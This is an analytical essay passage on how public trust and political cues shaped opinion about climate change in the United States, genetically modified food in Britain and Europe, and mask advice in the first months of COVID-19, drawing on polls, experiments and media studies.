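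On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought and heat wave, Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent sure the recent warming was not just natural variation. His testimony put the issue on the national agenda, according to *Sources and Amplifiers of Climate Change Denial* (Dunlap and Brulle, 2020). In the twenty years of American polls that Matthew Nisbet and Teresa Myers collected in 2007, just under 40 per cent of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect in 1986, nearly 60 per cent in the autumn of 1988 and about three-quarters by 1990. Concern didn't keep pace with awareness. In 1989 about a third of Americans told Gallup that they worried about it a great deal, and the share was no higher ten years later.

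The polls can't separate the effect of the testimony from that of the weather. The testimony also didn't mean that the American government had claimed the risk. The following May, the White House budget office altered Hansen's written testimony for another Senate hearing, and he complained publicly. Hansen himself was the default authority, with a NASA affiliation but without the support of its management.

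Many governments wanted an assessment from experts they had appointed, rather than from an independent advisory group like the one formed after Villach. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme therefore created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which first met in November 1988 and soon displaced that group. Freudenburg (2010) describes the IPCC's job as assessing the science, the effects of climate change and the options for limiting or adapting to it. Its first report, in 1990, provided the basis for the United Nations climate convention of 1992. More than 2,000 scientists eventually contributed to its work. Governments approve the summary of each report line by line, which makes it awkward for them to disown the findings later.

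Industry organised at almost the same time. Western Fuels, an association of coal-burning electricity suppliers, later wrote that it decided to "take a stand" when the controversy broke out in the summer of 1988, and that it found scientists who doubted the warnings. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to David Lipsky's book on climate denial, quote this account and describe such recruitment as the standard method from then on. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on emissions. Western Fuels also backed a 1991 advertising campaign that disputed the warming and had its own panel of scientific advisers. Brulle's *The Hidden Campaign to Spread Doubt about Climate Science* follows the effort through to a 1998 strategy document from the American Petroleum Institute.

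By the early 1990s, Americans could choose between two sets of scientists. A layperson could have learned something useful by looking into who was paying them, but few newspaper readers had the time.

### Scientists give way to politicians

In *Constructing climate change* (1996), the communication researcher Craig Trumbo analysed whom reporters quoted and how articles framed the issue in a decade of coverage by five national American newspapers. Scientists tended to appear where articles dealt with the problem and its causes, while politicians and interest groups appeared where they dealt with judgments and remedies. The coverage went through three phases, and scientists became less prominent as sources as the issue became more political.

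Trumbo's results may mean that scientists lost a contest over who should speak. They also fit a more ordinary explanation: newspapers moved on from whether the world was warming to what to do about it, so reporters called the people who make laws or lobby against them. Most climate scientists had only ever offered to say how serious the risk was.

Researchers differ on when politicians took over from scientists in climate coverage. Anderson dates politicians' growing influence to the late 1980s, when the story left the science pages. The University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax* describes a study by Sedona Chinn and colleagues, who searched about 62,000 articles published in 11 American newspapers between 1985 and 2017. They found that scientists were mentioned more often than politicians throughout the 1980s and 1990s, and that politicians moved ahead only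 in the 2000s. Both findings could be right, because scientists' lead may have shrunk for years before it disappeared, and because a count of mentions doesn't measure how often scientists were quoted.

### When the parties divided

The American parties once agreed on much of environmental policy. In 1970 the Senate unanimously passed amendments to the Clean Air Act. James Inhofe, who later became famous as a senator for calling global warming hysteria, co-sponsored the House bill when Congress strengthened the act again in 1990. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, cautions that this support was wide but shallow. Researchers had found differences between the parties' voting records since the early 1970s, and global warming made them much larger. From 1990 to 1997 conservatives fought what became the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting greenhouse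 gas emissions, disputing both the science and the cost.

Voters divided over climate change later. In the autumn of 1997 the Clinton administration campaigned for action on it, and the psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the debate. Overall opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved further apart. In 2000 the gap between the two parties' supporters on Gallup's question about how much they worried was still only 14 points. By 2017 the gap was 49 points, according to an essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank.

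Some of the change came quickly. The Shorenstein Center (2012), a media research centre at Harvard, reports that 62 per cent of Republicans agreed in 2007 that there was "solid evidence" of warming, but only 49 per cent did a year later and 35 per cent by October 2009. Among Democrats the figure was 86 per cent in 2007 and hardly changed the following year. Gallup asked a different question in 2015 and found that 89 per cent of Democrats expected global warming to happen within their lifetime, compared with 37 per cent of Republicans.

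So politicians divided first and the public followed, as Zaller's model predicts. This order doesn't show which politicians mattered, or whether someone else had influenced them.

### Why they divided

Republicans may simply have followed their leaders. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) offers good evidence that political messages mattered. It compares climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. How much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of whether they doubted climate change, but it made no difference to their views on evolution. If conservatives doubted climate change only because of religion or distrust of scientists, following the news should have mattered little for either subject. Tesler's survey experiment also suggests that Americans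 would be less sceptical about climate change if more Republicans in Congress believed in it.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue instead that Republicans were mainly reacting against Democrats. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of scepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001, and tracked news coverage using automated content analysis. Scepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. They also tested whether such cues could cause the change, in a survey experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online. In their Breakthrough Institute essay, they say that Republicans overwhelmingly heard about the dangers of climate change from politicians they opposed. The obvious example is Al Gore, who had promoted congressional hearings on the subject in the early 1980s, became Clinton's vice-president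 and in 2006 released *An Inconvenient Truth*.

Distrust alone doesn't explain a backlash, in which a warning lowers people's estimate of the danger. People who think a warning tells them nothing should keep their old estimate. For it to fall, they must think the source is more likely to sound the alarm when the danger is unreal than when it is real, perhaps because they suspect a pretext for regulation. They may instead be telling the pollster which side they are on, and the polls can't distinguish this from a real change in belief.

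The fall in 2008 fits a backlash better than it fits loyalty to Republican leaders. Republican belief in "solid evidence" dropped 13 points between 2007 and April 2008, just as the party was choosing John McCain, who favoured limits on emissions, as its presidential candidate. "Climategate", the leak of climate researchers' emails from the University of East Anglia, can't explain the drop to 35 per cent, because it came in November 2009, a month after that poll. Still, these are only a few surveys, and Republicans had also heard plenty of sceptical politicians. Merkley and Stecula's time series has a similar weakness, because Democrats talk about climate change most when a bill or treaty is at stake, which is also when Republicans and industry have most reason to attack it.

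The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap give a larger role to organised doubt. In their account, conservative think tanks challenged environmentalists' definition of global warming as a problem, and had a much better chance of succeeding after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. This is close to what Gusfield meant by a struggle over ownership, though the think tanks were trying to deny that there was a problem to own. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation and Its Impact* (2025) also describes well-funded campaigns against climate science, and adds that misinformation flourishes where politics is already polarised.

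Merkley and Stecula object, in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on who is to blame for climate denial, that there is relatively little evidence that the campaign directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way. Industry had been organising for about a decade before voters divided much, which supports their view. But their claim leaves room for indirect influence. The campaign could have split the public by persuading Republican politicians to oppose the treaty, or frightening the others into silence, even if no voter read a think tank's report. A study of news and polls would then attribute the split to the politicians, because they influenced voters directly. Dunlap and Brulle emphasise lobbying and political donations, which work on politicians, as well as doubt about the science.

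The influence of conservative media is harder to assess. Fox News began broadcasting in 1996, shortly before the gap opened, and its presenters gave Inhofe a friendly interview in 2015 after he brought a snowball onto the Senate floor as evidence against global warming. But people who already doubt climate change may choose such channels, and Merkley and Stecula describe the record of mainstream conservative outlets as mixed. Tesler's result doesn't isolate the effect of these media, since a conservative who follows the news closely may be hearing Fox's presenters, Republican senators and Gore.

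In 2012, Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins compared the effect of political cues on public concern about climate change with the effects of other influences. They combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly measure of concern. Cues from political elites and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage also mattered, but it largely depended on those two factors. Extreme weather had no effect on overall concern, and scientific information had very little. Because their measure covers the whole public, it is more useful for explaining changes in overall concern than for explaining the gap between the parties. A weak economy could lower concern among everyone, but it would not by itself explain why Republicans' belief fell in 2008 while Democrats' held nearly steady.

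There is strong evidence that politicians' cues drove the division, but only suggestive evidence that Democrats' cues contributed more than Republicans'. Organised doubt probably influenced the public mainly through politicians.

### What the IPCC settled

The IPCC gave governments and scientists a common account of the risk. Negotiators had a shared text to work from, and it became much harder for official bodies to contradict each other, as two American ones had done within a week in 1983. But the IPCC claimed authority over only part of the risk. It sets out possible responses without recommending one, so politicians still had to argue over what to do.

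The IPCC also had no direct way to reach most of the public. People learned of its findings through journalists, who, Boykoff and Boykoff (2007) argue, distorted them by following the professional norm of balance and presenting sceptics' views alongside the consensus. According to AIP, American media did not clearly report that scientists had resolved the controversy until around 2005, fifteen years after the IPCC's first report.

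By then the messengers were often partisan. In 2007 the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Gore, which probably hurt its standing among people who disliked him. After Inhofe's snowball speech, the Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse replied with NASA satellite maps and told the Senate that it could believe every major American scientific society or the senator with the snowball. His sources were credible, but a Republican watching would have seen a Democrat telling her which scientists to trust, and on Merkley and Stecula's account that may have made her trust them less.

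### Britain

Until the late 1990s, opinion in other industrial countries was much like opinion in the United States, according to AIP. Britain then diverged from the United States. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister with a chemistry degree, had warned of global warming in a speech to the Royal Society in September 1988. In 2008 Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which made emissions targets legally binding, and only a few MPs voted against it. In the Pew Research Center's 2015 survey, Conservative voters were less worried than Labour voters, but the gap was much narrower than the one between Republicans and Democrats.

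The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, compared newspapers in six countries and found that sceptical voices were far more common in Britain and the United States than in France, Brazil, China or India. If sceptical newspapers were enough to divide a public by party, Britain should have divided about as badly as the United States, but it did not. The main difference was that Britain lacked two large parties sending opposite cues. Similarly, Tesler found that, among a wider set of countries, the United States was the only one where interest in politics predicted both doubt among conservatives and belief among liberals.

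But Thatcher's government had recently defeated the coal miners' union and had less to lose by criticising coal than many Republicans did. British parties were also less polarised on other subjects, and either difference could account for the narrower gap. In the American case, the effects of Hansen's testimony, the drought, a presidential election and the founding of the IPCC are hard to separate because all four fell within six months of each other. Researchers also cannot test whether Americans would have divided sooner without the IPCC.

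## Genetically modified food in Europe and the United States

Genetically modified (GM) food, from crops or microbes whose genes scientists have altered, divided people mainly by continent, whereas climate change divided Americans by party. According to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology, GM seed produced over half of America's soya, a quarter of its maize and more than 70 per cent of its cotton around 2000. The European Union had stopped approving new GM products in 1999.

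Europeans had not always objected to GM food. Britain was among the first European countries to sell it, according to *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for the British Parliament. From the early 1990s Britons bought cheese made with an enzyme from GM yeast, and in 1995 and 1996 two supermarket chains introduced a GM tomato paste. The paste carried a label and sold well at Sainsbury's, as Nettleton (1999) recalled in a polemic against critics of GM food. Until 1996 most British people thought the benefits of such foods slightly outweighed the risks.

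### Mad cow disease and the soya shipments

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, appeared in British cattle in November 1986. By 1988 there were 1,000 infected animals. The government ordered the slaughter of suspected cases but paid farmers only half of each cow's value, and critics warned that farmers would hide sick animals and people would eat them. In 1990 the disease turned up in a cat, so it could evidently pass between species. In 1995 a television documentary reported the death of a nineteen-year-old from Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease in humans. James and Marks write in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (2006) that the government and the beef industry told people throughout this period that there was no risk.

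Officials had evidence that BSE was unlikely to infect humans. According to *Health, Hazards and Public Debate* (Dora 2006), their mistake was to treat "unlikely" as "no threat" and dismiss worried people as irrational. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that doctors had found a new form of CJD and that infected beef was the most likely cause. There were ten known victims, all young. Consumption of British beef fell by 40 per cent.

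After that, official reassurance about food was weaker evidence that the food was safe. Anyone who believed the government would call a food safe whether or not it was would learn nothing from hearing officials say that GM food was safe.

That autumn, North American soya and maize began to arrive in Europe with GM and conventional crops mixed together. People had been able to avoid the tomato paste, but soya goes into many processed foods, and nobody could tell which of them contained GM soya. Durant and Lindsey think this changed the argument more than anything about the technology itself. It also united groups that otherwise had little to do with each other, including Friends of the Earth, the Consumers' Association and the Soil Association, which represented organic farmers and was then fairly obscure.

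Over the next two years this loose coalition gained allies. In April 1998 the frozen food retailer Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-label products. In June the Prince of Wales called for a public debate, and in July English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, asked for a three-year halt to commercial planting.

### Pusztai and the newspapers

On 10 August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a food scientist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats that ate them. He had not published the work, and no other scientists had reviewed it. The institute suspended him, barred him from speaking to the media for almost four months and eventually forced him to retire after a 35-year career. Leading plant scientists called his findings a red herring. But the institute had silenced the one person who could answer detailed questions about the experiment,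 which helped create a risk information vacuum.

The government, by contrast, said a lot about GM crops. In January 1999 its advisory committee on releasing GM organisms reported no evidence that the crops would endanger British wildlife, and ministers announced £13 million of public investment in biotechnology. The government was therefore assuring people that the crops were safe while promoting the industry that made them. In early February the Conservative opposition called for a moratorium, ending a long consensus between the parties. A MORI poll around the same time showed that most people didn't trust ministers to make the right decisions for them on food safety.

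The *Daily Mail* and the *Express*, which were fighting each other for readers, then competed to attack GM food, and the *Independent on Sunday* began a campaign for a three-year freeze. On 12 February the *Guardian* printed a letter, arranged by an environmental organisation, in which about twenty scientists supported Pusztai. The *Independent* declared him "vindicated", though his work was still unpublished, and GM food led the national news for more than a week. Reporters also investigated the biotechnology interests of the science minister, Lord Sainsbury. The *Guardian* reported that he controlled the patent on a key gene, and wrongly added that Pusztai's potatoes contained it. Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside the prime minister's house.

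Durant and Lindsey's analysis of the coverage helps explain why scientists felt ignored. Political correspondents wrote the largest share of the news reports, while science and technology correspondents wrote no more than 15 per cent at any stage. Scientists lost ground to politicians over many years in American climate coverage, but the British argument about GM food was a political story from the time it became front-page news.

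In the same analysis, 25 per cent of articles on GM food in January 1999 mentioned BSE or a related term, compared with 13 per cent over the whole five months. Durant and Lindsey take this as strong confirmation that the BSE crisis helped bring on the GM food crisis. It is decent evidence of what journalists had in mind, but even in January three-quarters of the articles did not mention BSE.

By the summer of 1999, most of the food industry had given up GM ingredients, and Sainsbury's, which had done well with its GM tomato paste, said it would sell no more GM food. British opinion had gone from cautious approval in 1996 to sceptical disapproval by late 1999.

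The newspapers were only partly responsible for this. Durant and Lindsey argue that editors campaigned because they already sensed that readers were uneasy, and that the campaigns then increased the unease. They point out that the *Sunday Times* had once campaigned alone, without success, against the accepted scientific view of AIDS. They see the letter about Pusztai as only a trigger, and think something else might have worked as well. That is plausible, though it is easy to say about any trigger in hindsight.

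### Whom the British believed

The Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked people in 1996, 1999 and 2002 which organisations they trusted to tell the truth about modern biotechnology. James and Marks counted British respondents as trusting the "risk managers" if they named at least one of the three kinds of institution that developed or regulated the technology, which were industry, universities and the government. They counted respondents as distrusting the risk managers if they named only other bodies, such as consumer, environmental or religious organisations. The distrusting group was the largest in both 1996 and 1999.

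For that part of the public, consumer and environmental groups were the default authorities. They had an obvious advantage in earning trust based on shared values, since consumer organisations exist to represent consumers' interests. They also sold no GM seed, although organic farmers stood to gain from the controversy and the Soil Association's popularity boomed after it. But the survey can't show that people got their opinions from these groups, since some may have named Greenpeace because it agreed with them.

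The share of respondents with confidence in at least one of industry, universities and government fell from 40 per cent in 1996 to 34 per cent in 1999, then rose to 50 per cent in 2002. Of the three, only the fall for government was statistically significant. The later rise does not fit easily with Slovic's "trust asymmetry" hypothesis, which holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to rebuild. James and Marks suggest that scientific knowledge weakened this asymmetry, because people who did better on a science quiz trusted the risk managers more. However, the factors they tested explained no more than about a tenth of the variation on the dimension that best separated the groups. Press coverage also became more favourable after 1999, which may be enough to explain the rise. The first survey dates from the year of Dorrell's announcement, so the series can't show how much trust people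 had already lost because of BSE.

In *The media and genetically modified foods*, Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002) compared British attitudes before, during and after the heavy coverage of spring 1999. People thought GM food riskier as reporting increased and less risky as it declined, broadly as the social amplification framework predicts. They also came to think it less beneficial, and that change appeared to last. Their trust in the institutions responsible for protecting the public did not change.

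Trust in regulators was about the same after one of the fiercest press campaigns in recent British history. This doesn't contradict the Eurobarometer, which covers three years and asks about trust to tell the truth rather than to protect the public. Trust may also have been too low already to fall much further. But if perceived risk can rise and fall while trust stays the same, changes in trust can't have caused those changes in perceived risk.

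### Why Americans objected less

In a survey by the economist Jayson Lusk, reported in FoodNavigator's *US takes the biscuit* (2003), French and English consumers trusted what their food agencies told them about GM food much less than Americans did. Differences in knowledge don't explain this gap, because consumers in all three countries were about equally informed, according to a true-or-false test, and none of them very well. The French were nonetheless convinced that they knew a lot about the subject.

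Lusk's French and English respondents also worried more about the environment than the Americans did and were less hopeful that technology would improve society. A comparison of three countries can't separate the effects of these differences, and a European who doubts technology may doubt the agency that approves it for the same reason.

American acceptance may also have been weaker than it looked. *Consumer Concerns About Biotechnology*, a paper from 2000, cites 1999 Gallup figures in which half of Americans had heard little or nothing about biotechnology. American regulators treated most GM crops as equivalent to ordinary ones, so companies could often introduce a new crop just by notifying them. Food labels didn't tell shoppers about GM ingredients, so many Americans ate GM soya without having decided to trust anyone.

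*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* attributes the divergence between the two to recent changes in the politics of risk in Europe, since American health and environmental rules had earlier been stricter. *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*, in The Wilson Quarterly, cites the policy scholar Moore for the common view that scares unrelated to genetic engineering had damaged Europeans' confidence in science. BSE is the obvious example, but its timing fits Britain better than the rest of Europe. As Issues in Science and Technology notes, the BSE crisis reached the Continent in late 2000, after the EU had stopped approving GM products. Continental consumers had been reading about British beef since 1996, though, so BSE may have shaped their views before many of their own cattle were infected.

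### Whether trust comes first

Much of the advice to governments assumes that trust in a regulator leads people to see a technology as less risky and more beneficial, and therefore to accept it. If so, an agency that earns trust should eventually win acceptance for what it approves.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, tested this against an "associationist" account, in which people begin with a general feeling for or against GM food, and what they say about its risks, benefits and regulators mostly expresses that feeling. Three separate sets of data on the British public favoured the associationist account. Trust seemed to reflect whether people accepted GM food, and general feeling accounted for much of what trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptance had in common.

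The usual view that trust in a regulator reduces fear could be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that liking for GM food has a correlation of 0.6 with trust in the regulator and −0.6 with perceived risk, and that nothing else connects trust and risk. Trust and risk will then have a correlation of 0.6 × −0.6, or −0.36. A pollster who saw that trusting people were less afraid might tell the agency to improve its image. But among people who like GM food equally, trust and fear would be uncorrelated, so an agency that became more trusted without making anyone like the food more would not reduce fear.

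But the same three correlations would appear if trust made people like GM food and liking it made them less afraid. In that case, building trust would work. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish the two explanations, but an experiment can.

Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, ran an experiment with 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. They first measured each person's attitude to genetic modification in food. They then gave people either balanced, general information or information about a particular GM beer or yoghurt, and attributed it to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. Afterwards they asked about risks, benefits and trust in the source. The information hardly changed anyone's attitude, and the source it was attributed to made very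 little difference. People's existing attitudes predicted how far they trusted the source, and those who disliked GM food tended to suspect the source's motives.

This experiment is better evidence than a survey can offer, and its result agrees with Poortinga and Pidgeon. *Trust in Scientists and Food Manufacturers* (James, 2005) describes the wider research on whether trust affects support as mixed, with experiments tending to find little effect. But reading one leaflet from a consumer organisation is not much like hearing official statements about beef for ten years. The experiment also came after the European controversy, when many people had made up their minds. Trust may have more influence on support before people have any attitude to a new risk, because it can't yet be an expression of how they already feel about it. The studies of GM food can't settle this because most of them began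 too late.

The results are still discouraging for an agency that wants to build trust to make a disputed product acceptable. People who dislike the product tend to see the agency's efforts as salesmanship. Being trustworthy is worthwhile for other reasons, such as getting people to listen when the agency warns of a danger.

### New food agencies and a public debate

Dora writes that by the end of the 1990s it was widely accepted that advice on food safety and food production should come from different sources. Britain's agriculture ministry had been responsible for both. The Labour government elected in 1997 promised an independent Food Standards Agency, which opened in 2000. The EU founded the European Food Safety Authority in 2002.

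The rise in British confidence between 1999 and 2002 is weak evidence that the new arrangements succeeded. Confidence in industry and universities rose over the same years, which a food agency is unlikely to have caused, and the Eurobarometer question was about biotechnology in general, including medicine. The agencies did remove an obvious conflict of interest, which was a real improvement for people who judge a source by what it stands to gain. But there is little sign that this made them want GM food.

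In 2003 the British government consulted the public through a national debate called *GM Nation?*. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* places the debate within a wider change, in which people were becoming less willing to defer to official experts and governments responded by involving them more. The organisers held open meetings, which people with strong views are the most likely to attend. A survey that MORI ran with the University of East Anglia in the same year gives a better picture of everyone else. Most people were ambivalent about GM food, and among the rest, more thought it was bad than good. Like the consultations that made Canadians feel hoodwinked, the debate came late, but most British supermarkets had already stopped selling GM food, so its opponents had largely won.

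### No reason to want it

Trust may have mattered less than whether people saw a use for the product. When Gaskell, Allum and colleagues held discussion groups in ten European countries for *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (2004), participants kept asking why anyone needed to modify food when the shops were already full. They were generally positive about medical uses of the same technology. That difference is hard to explain by a general distrust of scientists or governments, since they were involved in both uses.

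The researchers then used 1999 Eurobarometer interviews with about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. They grouped respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations.

| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Share of that group in favour of encouraging it |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial and risky | 18% | 52% |
| Beneficial, not risky | 14% | 81% |
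| Risky, not beneficial | 62% | 17% |
| Neither | 6% | 27% |

Among people who saw a benefit, those who also saw a risk were 29 percentage points less likely to favour GM food. Among people who saw no benefit, seeing a risk made a difference of only 10 points. Gaskell and colleagues conclude that most sceptics had already rejected GM food because they saw no benefit in it, and that telling them about risk was more or less irrelevant. They compare GM food with mobile phones, which also raised health fears but which people bought in growing numbers because they were useful.

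The table leaves out everyone who was neutral or didn't know, so it makes Europeans look more decided than they were. The difference between the groups was also less important than it sounds. In a model that took account of trust, knowledge and other characteristics, allowing the effect of perceived risk to depend on perceived benefit raised the explained variation in support only from 27.0 to 27.3 per cent. Benefit predicted support more strongly than risk did in both versions, and trust had an effect of its own.

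A more serious objection follows from Poortinga and Pidgeon. If a general dislike of GM food makes people say that it is risky, it can also make them say that it is useless. Perceived benefit evidently depended on more than the products themselves, since Frewer and colleagues found in their tracking study that it fell during the press campaign, although the products had not changed. In the 1999 survey, 69 per cent of Americans but only 46 per cent of Europeans called GM food useful. Gaskell and colleagues, here and in earlier work such as *Worlds apart?*, give this gap as one of the more important reasons for the difference between the continents, but the controversy they are trying to explain may have caused part of it.

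People's support for the seven uses of biotechnology in the survey depended much more on whether they thought a use morally acceptable than on whether they thought it risky, and no sizeable group supported a use it considered immoral. Mallinson (2018) similarly links lower acceptance of GM food to a belief in the sanctity of food. In a 1999 report covered by Times Higher Education, British social scientists said that the public's concerns were partly ethical and political, and urged scientists to be frank about the limits of their knowledge. An agency can't answer a moral objection with a safety assessment, even if everyone believes the assessment.

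The explanations from trust and from benefit conflict less than they seem to, because the amount of trust a shopper needs depends on the benefit. A shopper who would pay £1,000 to avoid a certain illness, and who trusts the regulator, might put the chance that a GM food will cause it at 1 in 10,000. She would then pay 10 pence to avoid the risk, so she buys the GM version if it is 15 pence cheaper. A neighbour who dreads the illness equally but trusts the regulator less might put the chance at 1 in 5,000. He would pay 20 pence to avoid the risk, so he refuses, and the difference in trust decides who buys. But if the GM version costs and tastes the same, both refuse unless the regulator can persuade them that the risk is zero. Campaigners against GM soya therefore only had to leave people with some doubt, while the British government had to remove all of it, three years after telling them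 that it had been wrong about beef.

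## The first months of COVID-19

Official bodies claimed COVID-19 almost from the start. Health agencies already had the job of explaining infectious diseases, many people were used to taking their advice, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. But the agencies still knew little about how the virus spread when they had to start advising people. In the United States, even Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's institute for infectious diseases, suggested for much of February that the country would probably contain the virus safely, as Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues note in *Opinions as Facts* (2022). Unlike the many Europeans who had stopped believing officials before the argument over GM food began, people who believed officials about COVID-19 had to decide what to do when the advice changed.

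### The advice on masks

On 29 February the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public, but also that healthcare workers needed them. The next day the WHO posted that healthy people needed a mask only if they were looking after someone with a suspected infection. Stratechery's *Unmasking Twitter* collects these posts, along with one from 28 March in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, said it had no new mask guidance scheduled.

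Politicians and journalists passed the advice on. On 1 March, Vice President Mike Pence and the CNN anchor Jake Tapper urged viewers not to buy masks. Adams told Fox News that people who wore a mask improperly could raise their own risk of infection. These examples come from *Media and Government Officials Told Americans Not to Wear Masks* (2020), an article attacking the advice, published on 31 March by the conservative site The Federalist.

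In the *New York Times* on 17 March, Zeynep Tufekci, who taught information science at the University of North Carolina, argued that masks gave healthy people some protection and that officials had made themselves untrustworthy by sending a misleading message to manage a shortage. The Berkman Klein Center's *Why Telling People They Don't Need Masks Backfired* (2020) quotes her warning that official interventions can backfire if they "treat the public as an adversary". According to the UNC School of Information and Library Science's *Zeynep Tufekci*, a summary of her article, she wanted officials to tell people the "full painful truth" and ask hoarders to give some of their masks to local medical workers. A week later, the *Times*'s own advice page still gave "No" as the answer to whether readers should wear a mask, as aelkus observed in *Counter-Disinformation Is Dead* (2020).

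The two sides agreed on more than it seemed. Slate Star Codex's *Face Masks* (2020), a blog post on the dispute, noted that both accepted that surgical masks help stop sick people infecting others. Many infected people don't know they are infected, so this was already a reason for people who felt well to wear masks. A layperson could have followed this argument without knowing any virology, and might also have wondered why doctors needed masks if masks didn't work. Adams's post did not give a reasonable answer, which is that trained staff use masks better and meet more sick people.

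The mask shortage also made the official advice weaker evidence about whether masks worked, because an agency short of masks might discourage people from buying them either way. BSE had similarly weakened British reassurances about food.

Tufekci's credentials were in another field, and Goldman's novice would have had to count that against her, yet the CDC adopted her position within three weeks. Her case is a poor reason to prefer outsiders in general. People remember the outsiders who were right, and in the same weeks other people without medical training were telling large audiences that the danger was exaggerated.

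On 3 April 2020 the CDC recommended masks for members of the public without symptoms. In *The social amplification and attenuation of COVID-19 risk perception*, Hopfer, Fields and colleagues (2021) studied 7,024 American tweets about masks, posted between 24 January and 7 July 2020. Discussion of guidelines peaked when the CDC changed its advice and then fell, while arguments about whether masks work continued and tweets about the politics of the virus increased steadily. Hopfer and colleagues attribute the politicisation of masks partly to President Trump, who played down the virus and didn't set an example by wearing a mask. Masks may not yet have been a partisan issue at the end of March, when The Federalist, a conservative magazine, criticised officials for discouraging them. One article is weak evidence, but an initial lack of party division would fit Zaller's idea that people learn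 from political elites which position their side takes on a new issue.

### What the reversal did to trust

Tufekci's claim that officials damaged their own credibility is plausible. But a LessWrong post with the same title as her article, *Why Telling People They Don't Need Masks Backfired*, pointed out that she gave no evidence that this had happened in this case. Experiments have since provided some evidence, although they tested what happens when researchers remind people of a change.

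In *When guidance changes*, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey ran an online experiment with 1,900 Americans in early April 2020. Everyone saw the CDC's latest projection of coronavirus deaths. A randomly chosen group also read reminders that Trump had earlier played down the threat. People in this group found the government less credible and changed their own estimates of the death toll less in response to the projection. Trump's inconsistency therefore reduced the CDC's influence, even though the agency had made the projection itself.

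Jeremy Gretton and colleagues found that reminding people of changes in health guidance made public health authorities seem less trustworthy than reminding them of guidance that had stayed the same, according to the University of Waterloo. The effect disappeared if the researchers first warned people that advice might change.

*Policy Revisions During Crisis* describes a larger German experiment, with 10,500 people, in which inconsistent advice made the government seem less credible and less competent, however much people had trusted it before. Telling them that recommendations normally change as science advances helped so little that the improvement could have been chance. Across 65 countries, the same study found that governments facing electoral pressure changed their recommendations less often. If voters punish reversals, officials have a reason to keep repeating advice they no longer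 believe.

So reversals seem to reduce an institution's credibility when someone draws attention to them. The experiments can't show whether, or how far, trust in the CDC fell after 3 April, because people outside an experiment may not dwell on what an agency told them a month earlier. Many Americans followed the new advice. In a mid-April Gallup poll cited in Duckworth's *There Are 3 Things We Have to Do*, a third said they always wore a mask or cloth covering outside the home, a third sometimes did, and a third never did. In Hong Kong, close to 99 per cent of residents had worn masks since early February.

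### What politicians told people

Americans also heard different things about the virus depending on which politicians they followed. Green and colleagues (2020) analysed tweets about COVID-19 by members of the House and Senate. According to *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information*, they found that Democrats were more likely to mention threats to public health, personal safety and American workers, while Republicans were more likely to mention China, businesses, blame and reopening the economy. The researchers could correctly predict the party of a tweet's author from its content 76 per cent of the time. In *Meaningful messaging*, Box-Steffensmeier and Moses (2021) found that the parties' messages about COVID-19 also differed clearly in tone.

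A score of 76 per cent doesn't prove that the parties disagreed about the danger. A computer could tell apart two politicians who both thought the virus deadly if one wrote about nurses and the other about small businesses.

Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) examined whether Canadian politicians played the virus down in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*. They collected 33,142 tweets posted by 292 members of Parliament between 1 January and 28 March, and read all 1,260 that mentioned COVID-19. Members of the three national parties they studied promoted social distancing and hygiene in roughly equal proportions. None of the tweets suggested that concern was overblown or spread misinformation about the virus. However, the politicians hardly discussed the virus until early March.

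The Canadian public agreed about as much as its politicians did. Across 87 municipalities, the Conservative vote share had no significant relationship with how much people searched for "coronavirus" on Google. In a survey of 2,499 Canadians between 2 and 6 April, supporters of the three parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or in how much they distanced themselves from others, once the researchers controlled for ideology and background. Controlling for ideology could hide a party difference, since Conservatives tend to be right-wing, but Merkley and colleagues say the differences were very small to begin with.

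Ideology itself made a small difference. On a scale of perceived severity from 0 to 1, the most left-wing Canadians scored 0.87 and the most right-wing 0.71. Even the least worried group thought the virus was serious. No party was telling right-wing Canadians to worry less, so the gap probably came from their values or from other sources, such as American media.

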